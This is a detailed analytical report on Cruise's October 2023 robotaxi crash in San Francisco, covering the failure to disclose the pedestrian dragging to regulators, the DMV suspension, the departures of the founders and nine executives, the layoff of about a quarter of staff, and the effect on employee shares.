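# Cruise's leadership exits and layoffs after the October 2023 pedestrian dragging

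## The crash, the missing disclosure and who controlled Cruise

Cruise was a San Francisco company that developed and ran driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded it in 2013, and the carmaker General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then ran over her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of omitting the dragging when it briefed officials. By the end of the year, Vogt and Kan had resigned, Cruise had dismissed nine other leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff, and GM had put in new management.

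### Cruise in 2023

Cruise had 40 engineers when GM bought it and nearly 4,000 employees at the time of the crash, according to a Fortune investigation that drew on 11 former employees and contract workers (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to...*). The company opened a driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021 and had 70 robotaxis in the city by the end of 2022. By October 2023 it was also running limited services in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami and preparing for Nashville, Japan and Dubai. Its November 2023 recall of its driving software covered 950 units.

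State regulators had allowed this growth. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licensed the paid passenger service, let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco, although local officials had objected, as Fortune (2024) noted. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023, after an earlier crash, regulators told Cruise to halve its fleet immediately, according to a TechCrunch report cited in safety engineer Philip Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

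The pressure to grow was partly financial. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise and hoped for $1 billion in annual revenue from it by 2025. One former insider told Mathews of an internal goal of $150 million a year by the end of 2023. Former employees disagreed about whether the cars could support that pace. One said they "were not ready", while another described thorough testing before the 2022 launch. They may have been describing different periods, since the second was talking about a time when Cruise had only a few cars on the road.

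Vogt was chief executive and Kan was chief product officer. Gil West ran operations, Jeff Bleich oversaw legal affairs and policy, and David Estrada led government affairs, the team that dealt with regulators.

### GM's hold on the company

GM owned about 79 percent of Cruise's holding company, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had chaired the Cruise board since 2018. Mathews counted four GM executives among the seven directors in May 2024, after some changes to the board. That count may be slightly high, because the directors Pasricha (2024) listed two months later include three GM executives (Barra, Mark Reuss and Craig Glidden) and Jon McNeill, a member of GM's own board. GM's control hardly depended on the exact number, since it owned most of the equity.

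Cruise had already changed chief executives once under GM. Dan Ammann, a GM veteran, had run Cruise since 2019 and clashed with Barra over when the company should go public. He left at the end of 2021 and was replaced by Vogt, until then president and chief technology officer. Mathews does not establish that Ammann lost the job because of theclash. Within two months of Ammann's departure, Cruise was sending cars onto San Francisco's roads.

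It is less clear how closely GM watched Cruise from day to day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in a footnote to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM." The former employees who spoke to Mathews remembered a good deal of contact, and one said that "someone had some form of daily contact." They said that GM's head of product safety and its assistant general counsel met regularly with senior Cruise leaders, and that Cruise sent mileage reports to GM managers and told GM about every major incident and its response.

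Both accounts can be right. Mathews also found that GM left regulatory, legal and press work to Cruise's own executives, and this work went wrong in October. But if Cruise routinely reported major incidents to GM, GM probably heard something about this one early. Neither account shows whether GM heard about the dragging.

### The crash

The crash happened at 9:29 p.m. at Fifth and Market Streets in downtown San Francisco. Most of the public detail comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, whose redacted analysis is appended to the Quinn Emanuel report. A woman crossed against the pedestrian signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its hood and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car, which reached her about 0.8 seconds later at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent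 judged that the Cruise car may not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either.

The dragging had a separate cause. After an impact, the car's software estimated where it had been hit from the positions it had recorded for nearby objects an instant before. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar (the laser sensors this system relied on) detected only one bent leg, sticking out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane and stop there. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

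The first halt therefore lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then moved off with the woman underneath, reached 7.7 mph and covered about 20 feet. It stopped when one rear wheel began rotating differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, its programming would have let it keep driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without checking.

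Koopman, in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), points out that this pullover maneuver was a safety feature meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a safe state after something goes wrong. It became dangerous because the car did not detect the person beneath it. Cruise (2023) estimated that, before it fixed the software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had by then driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 40 percent at the higher rate and about 5 percent at the lower, so the crash is more consistent with the higher rate.

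The woman survived with serious injuries. Cruise later settled with her for somewhere between $8 million and $12 million.

### What Cruise knew, and what officials heard

Some people working for Cruise may have known about the dragging within minutes. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. A remote assistance operator in Arizona, who monitored the cars and helped them when they got stuck, later told a Cruise interviewer that you could "see and hear the bumps." Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know almost at once, and that the crisis team had to work it out for itself the next morning. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers were more cautious. They were unable to interview that operator, and apart from the contractor's pictures they found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee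 knew that night.

The record is much firmer from 3:45 a.m., when Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in the crash channel on Slack that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath. "I believe so," Wood replied. Seventy-seven employees were in the channel. The Full Video, a 45-second recording from nine cameras that shows the dragging, had been available since 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28. By then a crisis meeting of more than 100 people was under way. The car's second movement came up in that meeting and again among senior leaders at 6:45.

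The information was circulating widely before the first briefing. The staff who met officials on 3 October had settled on a routine of giving an overview, playing the Full Video and then waiting for questions. Before the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, a Cruise lawyer called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. The table is based on Quinn Emanuel's reconstruction of the day.

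| Time | Officials | The Full Video | The dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's Office | Wood played it twice over a poor connection | Nobody raised it |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | It froze and blacked out; Wood once paused it after the impact and did not resume | Nobody raised it |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | The two sides disagree on whether Cruise showed it | Cruise did not mention it |
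| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | Cruise's employee recalls offering it; the CPUC analyst denies this | Cruise did not mention it |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | Wood played it several times without trouble | Officials asked, and Cruise confirmed it |

(The law firm also gives 9:05 a.m. for the Mayor's Office meeting, but it has Wood preparing for NHTSA at that hour, so the later time is more likely.)

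Cruise sent NHTSA the recording at 1:40 p.m., less than three hours after the meeting. An hour later it filed its first written crash report, which had to cover "post-crash details" but left out the dragging. That omission had the most serious legal consequence of anything Cruise did that day. The U.S. Attorney's Office gave the same account of the failed video and the incomplete report in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise accepted responsibility for the report in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a criminal charge but do not pursue it if the company meets agreed conditions.

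How much of the video the DMV saw remains in dispute. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the footage ended at the car's first stop and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled playing the Full Video, but one shared the DMV's recollection. A search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought the weight of the evidence suggested that Cruise had played the Full Video and that connection trouble had probably hidden the end of it. It considered the dispute "beside the point" because nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging in words.

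That seems right about disclosure, but the afternoon meeting gives some evidence of how much a working video would have achieved. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the Full Video, and both immediately noticed that the car moved again. One compared it to a "jolt of lightning." City officials also noticed. This lends some support to Cruise's claim that the video could inform people by itself. It also makes it hard to believe that a roomful of DMV and Highway Patrol officials watched the whole recording and didn't notice the car moving again, though some Cruise witnesses suggested that officials had looked away in shock.

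On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for complete footage. Three days later Cruise showed the department a nine-minute compilation that lacked the camera angles with the clearest view of the impact and the pullover maneuver. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the full video the same day. At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV official told Cruise that it had misled the department.

### The suspension and the outside review

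On 24 October, the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for testing and one for public service. Hours earlier, Barra had promoted Cruise's expansion plans on a call with financial analysts. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. Cruise could still test cars in California with a human driver at the wheel.

In its order, the California DMV gave two grounds for the suspension. First, the car had moved with a pedestrian underneath it, which raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely when people were involved. Second, on 3 October Cruise did not tell the department about this maneuver, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the vehicles were safe. Quinn Emanuel later called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound", meaning the way Cruise had handled its regulators.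 That explanation fits the second ground much better than the first. Full disclosure might have earned Cruise a more patient hearing, but the DMV would still have had to consider the dragging itself.

Cruise announced on 26 October that it was pausing all its driverless operations nationwide. Fortune (2023) reported that it was then operating in three states, although Mathews's list of cities implies four. In mid-November Cruise also took its remaining human-supervised and manually driven cars, about 70 in total, off public roads.

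Cruise's board hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after the suspension, to establish what the company had told government officials. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They gave the boards of Cruise and GM spoken summaries and recommendations well before the written report of 24 January 2024. When Cruise published the report's conclusions, it accepted all of them.

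The lawyers interviewed no regulators or other public officials, so their conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead rests on Cruise's own records and the memories of people whose jobs and reputations were at stake. They decided what the DMV had probably seen without questioning anyone from the DMV. The layoffs also made some witnesses unavailable, and the review did not cover the safety of the cars. Within those limits, the documents are strong evidence because most of the messages were written before anyone knew there would be an investigation.

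Quinn Emanuel worked jointly for Cruise LLC, GM Cruise Holdings and General Motors Holdings, so the parent company was a client as well as the owner. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith discussed this arrangement in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) and observed that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing from GM's. Cruise had to file three crash reports with NHTSA. The lawyers recorded that only the last, submitted on 3 November, mentioned the dragging, and that Cruise added it at GM's urging. They did not name anyone at GM who took part or explain what GM had known during the month before.

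## How the founders and nine other leaders were removed

### The founders resign

On Saturday 18 November 2023, Vogt emailed Cruise's staff an apology. The company's cars were off the road, and the outside review was less than a month old. He accepted responsibility "for the situation Cruise is in today" (The Washington Times, 2023). In a longer extract published by The Deep Dive, he told employees that the company had to return with a new plan and improve how it worked with regulators and the press. He resigned the next day. Carscoops found the email much humbler than his public farewell, in which he praised Cruise's staff and its future.

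Co-founder Dan Kan quit on Monday, after the CEO resigned. In a 30-minute call with staff, which Forbes obtained, Barra called the loss of the two founders an "opportunity to start our rebuilding," according to SiliconANGLE's *Storms hit Cruise as co-founder Dan Kan quits following resignation of CEO* (2023).

Pressure from GM seems likely, but there is no direct evidence that it forced either founder out. Vogt was certainly losing control. Axios' *GM's Cruise fires key leaders amid robotaxi investigations* reports that GM had sent in its own general counsel, Craig Glidden, to oversee Cruise's legal, policy, communications and finance teams. Vogt's Saturday email reads as if he expected to help write the new plan. The board may have stepped in overnight, or he may have written the apology knowing that he would leave.

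Even less is known about Kan's reasons for leaving. Quinn Emanuel reported that he attended the 6 a.m. crisis meeting on 3 October but did not attribute any decision about disclosure to him. Communications head Aaron McLear also left after the crash. Cruise acknowledged his departure in January 2024 but gave no date or specific reason.

### The nine dismissals

On 13 December, Cruise told employees that nine people had "departed" following "an initial analysis" of the crash and the company's response, according to the memo quoted in Fox Business' *GM's Cruise cutting 24% of workforce, fires 9 execs*. Bloomberg reported more bluntly, in Transport Topics' *Cruise Lays Off 900, Multiple Executives as Fallout Worsens*, that Cruise had cut the executives who managed its response. A Cruise spokesperson told Axios that the company needed new leadership to rebuild trust, and GM called the decisions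 "a necessary step." Neither company publicly accused any of the nine of a specific failing.

Cruise confirmed to Reuters that West, Bleich and Estrada were among the nine, according to Smart Cities Dive. *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens* (Lynch, 2023) also names Prashanthi Raman, the vice president of global government affairs, citing people familiar with the matter. Cruise said the nine also included leaders from safety and systems but did not name them. Quinn Emanuel's report lists many people who worked on the briefings but does not identify which of them lost their jobs.

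The published counts of departures differ because they cover different groups. Cruise counted nine departures in December and separately listed its chief executive, chief product officer and communications head, for a total of 12. Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departed employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators. The simplest explanation is that one of the 12 had no part in the briefings, but neither document has a full list to confirm this. The layoffs of 14 December also removed people who had worked on the response but were not among the 11.

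Cruise dismissed the nine leaders six weeks before Quinn Emanuel finished its written report. Before the dismissals, the boards had heard some of the lawyers' findings and their recommendation to evaluate the existing senior leadership. Quinn Emanuel linked the December departures to that recommendation.

Cruise acted before the inquiry had ended and while the evidence was still incomplete. Only after the 14 December layoffs did the lawyers learn about two remote assistance operators whose accounts suggested that staff had noticed the car's second movement as it happened. Acting early made sense if Cruise mainly wanted regulators to deal with new people, but it was a weaker basis for judging individuals, particularly since the public explanation treated all nine alike. The January report does make it possible to compare the removals with what the best-known leaders had done.

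### Vogt, West and McLear

Vogt took control of the media response soon after midnight on 3 October. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that, at a meeting with more than 140 invitees, he chose camera angles and wanted to release only the four seconds in which the Nissan hit the woman, to avoid showing her injuries. He also told the meeting that "nothing would be shared or done" with the media without his approval. At 1:06 a.m. he sent Bleich and Estrada his four-second cut, in which the Cruise car does not appear.

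This was probably less bad than it looks. Cruise's leaders probably did not yet know about the dragging, and the lawyers found no evidence that anyone showed the clip to a regulator. Early news stories had also left out the Nissan, which had hit the pedestrian first, as Vogt said.

Vogt's conduct later that morning is harder to defend. At 6:25 a.m., West messaged him and five other leaders that the car had moved another one or two vehicle lengths after the collision. In reply, Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, which he thought "might be quite powerful." West suspected that the Cruise car would have stopped and never hit the woman. The software writer Dan Luu includes the exchange in his notes on the report. West's 6:25 message didn't mention that the woman was under the car, so Vogt may not yet have understood what the movement meant.

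The dragging came up at the 6:45 a.m. leadership meeting, so those present could no longer say they didn't know about it. Vogt, McLear and others discussed whether to correct the press statement, which Vogt and McLear had heavily edited during the night, but left it unchanged. One person told the lawyers that the group feared it "would lose credibility" by changing the statement.

In Luu's summary of the report's timeline, Vogt and McLear decided neither to share the full video with the media nor to alter the statement. Vogt had reserved media decisions for himself a few hours earlier, so it seems unlikely that the statement stayed up without his consent. Bryant Walker Smith, however, reads the report as not expressly implicating Vogt in this decision, which the main text attributes to the leadership team.

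Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. CNBC, ABC News and other outlets published versions of this. McLear held that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press." When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet, Cruise decided not to respond. It did not remove the "complete stop" line from its talking points until 13 October, after a company lawyer objected.

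Smith calls this the "undeniably egregious part" and argues that misleading the public became intentional at some point. That seems right. A company may decline to talk to reporters, but Cruise had already given them an account, and its leaders chose not to correct it once they knew it was misleading.

At 12:40 p.m. that day, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and West decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case." Cruise later estimated that such collisions were rare, which gives him some support. But the company now knew that its cars could drive on with a person trapped underneath, and the rarity of such crashes was a weak reason to keep the cars running before that problem was fixed.

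About 20 hours after the crash, Vogt and West shut down the crisis group. Quinn Emanuel called this inexplicable, because the crisis was still going on. Some employees proposed a smaller group that would keep meeting. Bleich supported the idea, but nobody set it up.

While the crisis meeting was still under way, West had at least passed on the news that the car had moved. But three weeks later he asked Bleich for a list of the DMV's concerns because he had not seen the details. Vogt complained after the suspension that he had received "inconsistent reports as to what was shared." Raman said that while they were travelling to Tokyo, she had told him about the tense 16 October meeting with the DMV. Quinn Emanuel thought that Vogt's complaint, even if true, strengthened the case for new leaders.

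Luu partly defends Cruise as a whole, arguing that the behavior the lawyers condemned is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more transparent than most large companies in it. This norm may explain why experienced managers saw so little wrong with what they were doing, but it does less to excuse them, because Cruise was operating cars on public streets under permits that depended on regulators being able to judge the cars' safety.

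### Bleich and Estrada

Estrada wanted regulators to see a shortened video too. At 1:10 a.m. he told Raman to show the impact and the woman landing in front of the Cruise car, then "Cut it there." Raman and a colleague argued for showing the longest footage available. By 8:17 a.m. Estrada was planning to show the DMV both a short clip and the Full Video, and Bleich agreed. This is good evidence that neither man was trying to keep the Full Video from the DMV.

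Eleven minutes later, though, Estrada emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that by then 109 named employees had attended meetings where the dragging came up. Estrada does not seem to have been at either meeting, but he belonged to the crisis channel where Wood had posted the information hours before.

Both executives then skipped the preparatory call for the DMV briefing, although they were about to meet the director in person. Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, told the lawyers that he watched the officials' reactions more than the video and left still unaware of the dragging. He remembered learning about it around noon, which would have been almost as soon as the meeting ended. Nobody at Cruise then went back to the DMV to explain the dragging.

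Both also missed the 13 October call in which NHTSA explained why it was opening an investigation, a step that could lead to a recall. When a colleague warned Estrada that the investigation was coming, he replied that it sounded like something they could address in Washington the following week. He also missed the DMV meetings on 13 and 16 October. On 23 October he assured Bleich that there was "[n]o indication whatsoever" that the department was considering a revocation, and the suspension came the next morning. In fairness, he had just spoken to the DMV's director, who by Estrada's account said he did not know what his staff would do.

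Bleich has the better record after the suspension. On 24 October he told Estrada that people would not trust Cruise employees' word and that the company should hire an outside firm, according to Luu's transcription. The board hired one the next day. At a staff meeting on 30 October, he asked employees to wait for the facts instead of giving the defense of the first NHTSA report that his lawyers had drafted.

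Bleich also pressed for the third NHTSA report to include the dragging. One of his lawyers thought this unnecessary because a recall notice would cover it, but Bleich held to his instruction that the filing be "complete and accurate." However, he had not reviewed either of the earlier reports, and he asked for the first one on the same day he spoke to GM, so GM deserves some of the credit for the correction.

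Quinn Emanuel concluded that senior lawyers and government affairs staff were mainly responsible for disclosure, and that an engineer like Wood should not have had to handle it. This fits the removal of Bleich and Estrada well. The case for removing people from safety and systems is weaker. The firm listed systems integrity among the teams with deficient leadership, but it did not examine Cruise's safety processes, and safety staff had asked whether to ground the fleet. Without the names of the people removed from those teams, outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise had other grounds.

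### Intent and the false report

Quinn Emanuel attributed Cruise's failures to poor leadership, bad judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its best argument was that hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense. Cruise sent NHTSA the Full Video and discussed the dragging with city officials on 3 October, and the agencies could be expected to talk to each other.

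Some of the messages suggest otherwise. Shortly after the DMV briefing, a Cruise lawyer told Raman that her "bigger concern" was that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's second movement, according to Luu. Two interviewees gave second-hand accounts of a colleague's relief that the department had not noticed, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet." Quinn Emanuel replied that relief afterwards does not establish an intent to deceive beforehand. That is true of the briefing, but it does less to explain why Cruise still did not tell regulators in the following days, when at least one lawyer knew they had missed the second movement.

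In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal crime. The U.S. Attorney's Office charged it with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the crash investigation. The charge concerned the written report of 3 October, which left out the dragging. Prosecutors noted that Cruise's second report left it out too.

The two conclusions are compatible if the first applies only to what Cruise staff said in the briefings. When Cruise released the Quinn Emanuel report, it limited the finding to the "oral briefings on October 3." The law firm itself stated more broadly that the evidence did not establish that employees had sought to mislead regulators about the crash, which is hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted.

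There is little sign that employees conspired to file a false report. A paralegal drafted it and told the lawyers that he did not know about the dragging. Colleagues made small changes, such as replacing "launching" with "deflecting" to describe how the Nissan threw the woman, but nobody discussed adding the second movement. Some employees said they thought the form covered only the collision, although it asked for "post-crash details." For the second report, the paralegal asked whether there were any updates, including on the woman's condition. A colleague said no, meaning only her condition, and the paralegal filed the same account again without a lawyer's review.

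A lawyer who approved the first report had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" that same morning, so she knew about it, though she may have misunderstood what the form required. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement whose intent the charge was based on, and because Cruise settled, no court had to decide. Companies also have reasons to settle cases they might win. Cruise's admission is therefore strong evidence that the report was false, but weaker evidence of what any one person was thinking.

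The three-year deferred prosecution agreement required Cruise to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance program and report to prosecutors every year. In a statement quoted in Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*, Glidden promised that the company would comply "under new leadership."

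The departures helped Cruise get these terms. Among its reasons for settling, the U.S. Attorney's Office listed Cruise's internal investigation, its cooperation and the fact that employees "identified as responsible for the conduct at issue" no longer worked there, but it did not name them. The conduct at issue was the false report. Quinn Emanuel's account of how staff drafted the report does not mention West or Estrada, and Bleich had not reviewed the report, so the office was probably referring at least partly to less prominent employees. Its statement does not show that each of the dismissed leaders had done something criminal.

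### The unanswered question about GM

All 12 departures in Cruise's count were from Cruise itself. Smith complains that the Quinn Emanuel report includes almost nothing about GM. This omission leaves readers little way to judge whether anyone at GM shared the blame. He contrasts the lawyers' remark about Cruise's independence with their account of GM's part in the third NHTSA report.

The evidence gives good reasons for removing several of Cruise's leaders, but it cannot show that they alone were responsible. The firm had some reason to focus on Cruise, because the boards had asked it to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators and GM did not conduct the 3 October briefings. GM's one documented intervention also made Cruise more honest. But GM's interest in the third report raises the question of why the first two had gone uncorrected for a month, especially if Cruise told GM about every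 major incident, as former employees said. GM's chief executive also chaired the Cruise board that received the lawyers' advice on replacing the leadership.

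## The layoff of a quarter of the staff

### The contract workers

The first people to lose their jobs after the crash were contract workers employed by vendors and staffing agencies. On 9 November 2023, while Vogt was still chief executive, Cruise ended the contracts of some of the workers who cleaned, charged and serviced its driverless taxis or dealt with customers, according to CBS News' *Cruise contract workers laid off after robotaxi service halted*. Cruise did not disclose how many it was letting go.

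With the cars off the road, many of these workers had little to do. Mathews found that testing moved into garages and onto private tracks, and that remote assistance staff in Arizona, who had no cars to monitor, spent their shifts labeling thousands of video clips. One of them, who was on duty the night of the crash, told Mathews about losing their job in November. The cuts that month may therefore have gone beyond the jobs Cruise listed.

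Cruise ended more contract assignments in December and later let go many of its remaining contractors. The 24 percent figure in most accounts of the layoffs covers only full-time employees, so it understates how many people lost work. No public total exists for the contractors.

### The reduction in force of 14 December

On 14 December, the day after Cruise dismissed the nine leaders, it announced that it would lay off 24 percent of its full-time employees. Mo Elshenawy, by then Cruise's president and chief technology officer, wrote in a memo to all staff that these employees would lose their jobs "through no fault of their own" (Cruise, 2023).

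Cruise had tied the dismissals to its analysis of the crash and the company's response, but Elshenawy said the layoff was happening because Cruise was no longer expanding quickly and did not need as many people in certain cities and facilities. Transport Topics also distinguished the dismissals from the layoff. Quinn Emanuel made the distinction slightly less clear by describing the layoff alongside the removal of senior leaders in the report Cruise filed with the CPUC. There is no sign, however, that Cruise chose the 24 percent for their part in the crash response.

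Moments after the memo, Cruise emailed each employee to say whether they still had a job. Those laid off got a second email with their terms and could use Cruise's email and Zoom until 10 a.m. Pacific time to say goodbye. Elshenawy apologized for using email instead of holding conversations and said it let Cruise tell everyone at once.

Wessling (2023) reported in *Cruise lays off 900 employees, 24% of robotaxi workforce* that Cruise had 3,800 employees before the cut. Twenty-four percent of that is 912, which fits the widely reported figure of 900.

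State records account for only some of these people. LayoffTracker's *Cruise LLC layoffs in 2023*, which compiles the mass-layoff notices employers file with states, lists 359: 182 in the San Francisco Bay Area, 110 in Phoenix and 67 in Bellevue, Washington. Another LayoffTracker page lists 330 at the San Francisco headquarters, compared with 121 on the first page. Using the higher number brings the total to only 568. Many Cruise employees worked remotely, and the notices may have missed them, so the records are more reliable for where the cuts fell than for how many people were laid off.

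Most of the lost jobs were in commercial operations, field work and corporate departments. Cruise also cut some technical staff but largely spared engineering. According to SiliconANGLE's *GM's Cruise autonomous vehicle unit lets go 900 employees, plus nine execs* (2023), engineers made up the bulk of the workforce. If that means more than half, the other departments had fewer than 1,900 people in total. If those departments had taken four-fifths of the cuts, they would have lost at least 38 percent of their staff. The layoff therefore probably removed much more than a quarter of the staff outside engineering.

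### What the leavers received

Departing employees stayed on the payroll until 12 February 2024 and could then receive another eight weeks' pay. Those with more than three years at Cruise got two further weeks for each additional year. The memo and Automotive Dive gave eight weeks as the base amount, but CNN's *GM self-driving arm Cruise is laying off 24% of its workforce* (2023) described it as a maximum that depended on length of service.

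The real severance in this package was the eight weeks. Cruise would probably have had to pay most of these people from 14 December to 12 February anyway, because that period is exactly the 60 days' notice that US law generally requires large employers to give before a mass layoff.

Cruise also paid the 2023 bonus at its target level in January and subsidized health coverage until the end of May. Employees on work visas could stay on the payroll until 24 March instead of taking a lump sum, which gave them more time to sort out their immigration status. These terms applied to Cruise's own employees. The memo's only mention of contract workers is that more of their assignments had ended.

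### The crash and the costs

Before the crash, Cruise had planned to enter more than a dozen new cities in 2024. In his memo, Elshenawy replaced this plan with a relaunch in one city, which he did not name, using the Chevrolet Bolt, the electric car that most of the existing fleet was based on. Cruise stopped work on the 2024 version of the Origin, a van without a steering wheel or pedals that GM was building for it. Automotive Dive reported that the two companies had intended to deploy about 5,000 Origins. The job cuts fit the smaller plan, because a company launching in one city needs far fewer people to open depots, run fleets and sell rides.

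But Cruise was also very expensive. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from General Motors' 2023 annual report. The adjusted loss excludes interest, tax and one-off items such as restructuring.

| Year | Revenue | Adjusted loss | Cash used in operations | GM's new investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 2023 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

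GM reclassified most of Cruise's small revenue as interest and other non-operating income, so rides probably brought in very little. Cruise's cash and securities fell from $2.9 billion to $1.3 billion during 2023. At that year's rate of spending, $1.3 billion would have lasted about eight months, although Cruise also had credit arrangements with GM. Even without the crash, Cruise would have needed new funding or spending cuts in 2024.

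In November 2023, GM said it would cut spending on Cruise by "hundreds of millions of dollars," and Barra told investors that spending would be "substantially lower" in 2024. By the end of January, the planned cut had grown to $1 billion, according to Michigan Public (2024), which also reported that Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023.

The layoff can explain only a small part of that saving. GM recorded $529 million in restructuring charges at Cruise for 2023, made up of $212 million related to suppliers, $67 million for employee separations and $250 million in non-cash charges, mainly write-downs of assets. The $67 million comes to about $74,000 for each of the 900 people laid off. If that was roughly 16 weeks of pay and benefits, their jobs had cost about $220 million a year, or around a fifth of the $1 billion. The estimate is rough because the charge may include payments to the dismissed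 executives and probably leaves out some of the cost of share awards. The rest of the saving had to come from elsewhere, probably including the Origin, suppliers and the canceled expansion.

I think most of the layoff was due to the crash and the suspension that followed. GM was still raising its spending on Cruise in 2023, and Barra was promoting expansion until the day the DMV acted. A company mainly trying to save money would also have cut more engineers, since GM attributed the growing losses mostly to development, but Cruise largely protected them. Running the taxis was evidently not the main expense, because the adjusted loss was about $0.8 billion in the last quarter of 2023, when the driverless fleet was parked for most of the time, compared with $732 million in the quarter before.

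The losses help explain why GM did not keep the idle staff until the cars could return. GM could have afforded to, since on 1 December it advanced $10 billion to buy back its own shares. But Cruise had no date for resuming service, and each month of waiting added to a loss that had already grown by 43 percent in a year. GM might have waited longer if Cruise had cost it less. Without the crash, Cruise would probably still have faced some cuts in 2024, but they would have come later and affected different people.

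### What happened to employees' shares

The crash also cost many employees, including people who kept their jobs, money they had already earned. Part of their pay came as restricted stock units, which turn into shares once an employee has worked for a set time, usually over four years at Cruise. Shares in a private company are normally hard to sell. Cruise's *A new kind of equity program* (2022) described job seekers as having to choose between a start-up's potential and a public company's easily sold stock. Cruise launched the program that March, letting employees sell their shares every quarter. GM spent about $0.6 billion buying them in 2022 and $0.3 billion in 2023.

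On 16 November 2023, Vogt suspended the program that let employees sell their shares. Reuters reported that he told staff the halt to driverless operations had "pushed out our commercialization and revenue generation timelines" and that the last valuation no longer reflected Cruise's situation. Some employees now owed tax on shares they could no longer sell. A batch had vested on 15 October, after the crash but before the DMV's suspension, and Teslarati reported that workers feared large tax bills based on the earlier, higher valuation.

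Two days later Vogt apologized and promised a limited share sale, according to GM Authority (2023). He resigned the next day. The terms in Elshenawy's December memo avoided a repeat of the problem. Everyone, including those leaving, would receive the shares due on 15 January and owe no tax on them until Cruise gave people a way to sell, though the price would depend on a new valuation.

Bensinger (2024) reported in *Exclusive-GM's Cruise valuation slashed by more than half, adding to woes* that this valuation was $11.80 a share, down from $24.27 a quarter earlier. An employee due 1,000 shares in January would have received $11,800 before tax instead of $24,270. A former employee told Mathews that GM offered about $11 to $12 a share, compared with around $25 at the end of 2023.

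By May 2024 Cruise had stopped awarding stock units and paid its staff only in cash. This protected them from another collapse in the share price, but it also meant they would not gain from a recovery. Cruise had used stock to recruit people, and it now needed its remaining engineers to rebuild the service.

### The witnesses who left

The layoffs also made it harder to establish what had happened on the night of the crash. The two remote assistance operators who seem to have noticed the car's second movement had spoken to a Cruise interviewer in October, before Quinn Emanuel's review began. By the time the law firm learned of them and asked for interviews, both had lost their jobs, Mathews reported. One declined and the other did not respond, so the lawyers relied on the Cruise interviewer's notes.

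Quinn Emanuel also could not interview four other contractors who had gone to the scene. The firm said some people declined to talk after Cruise eliminated their positions, while others did not reply. The agent who lost their job in November told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever contacted them about the crash. That agent may have had little to add about the dragging, because the 14-second video that circulated in the control room ended before it began.

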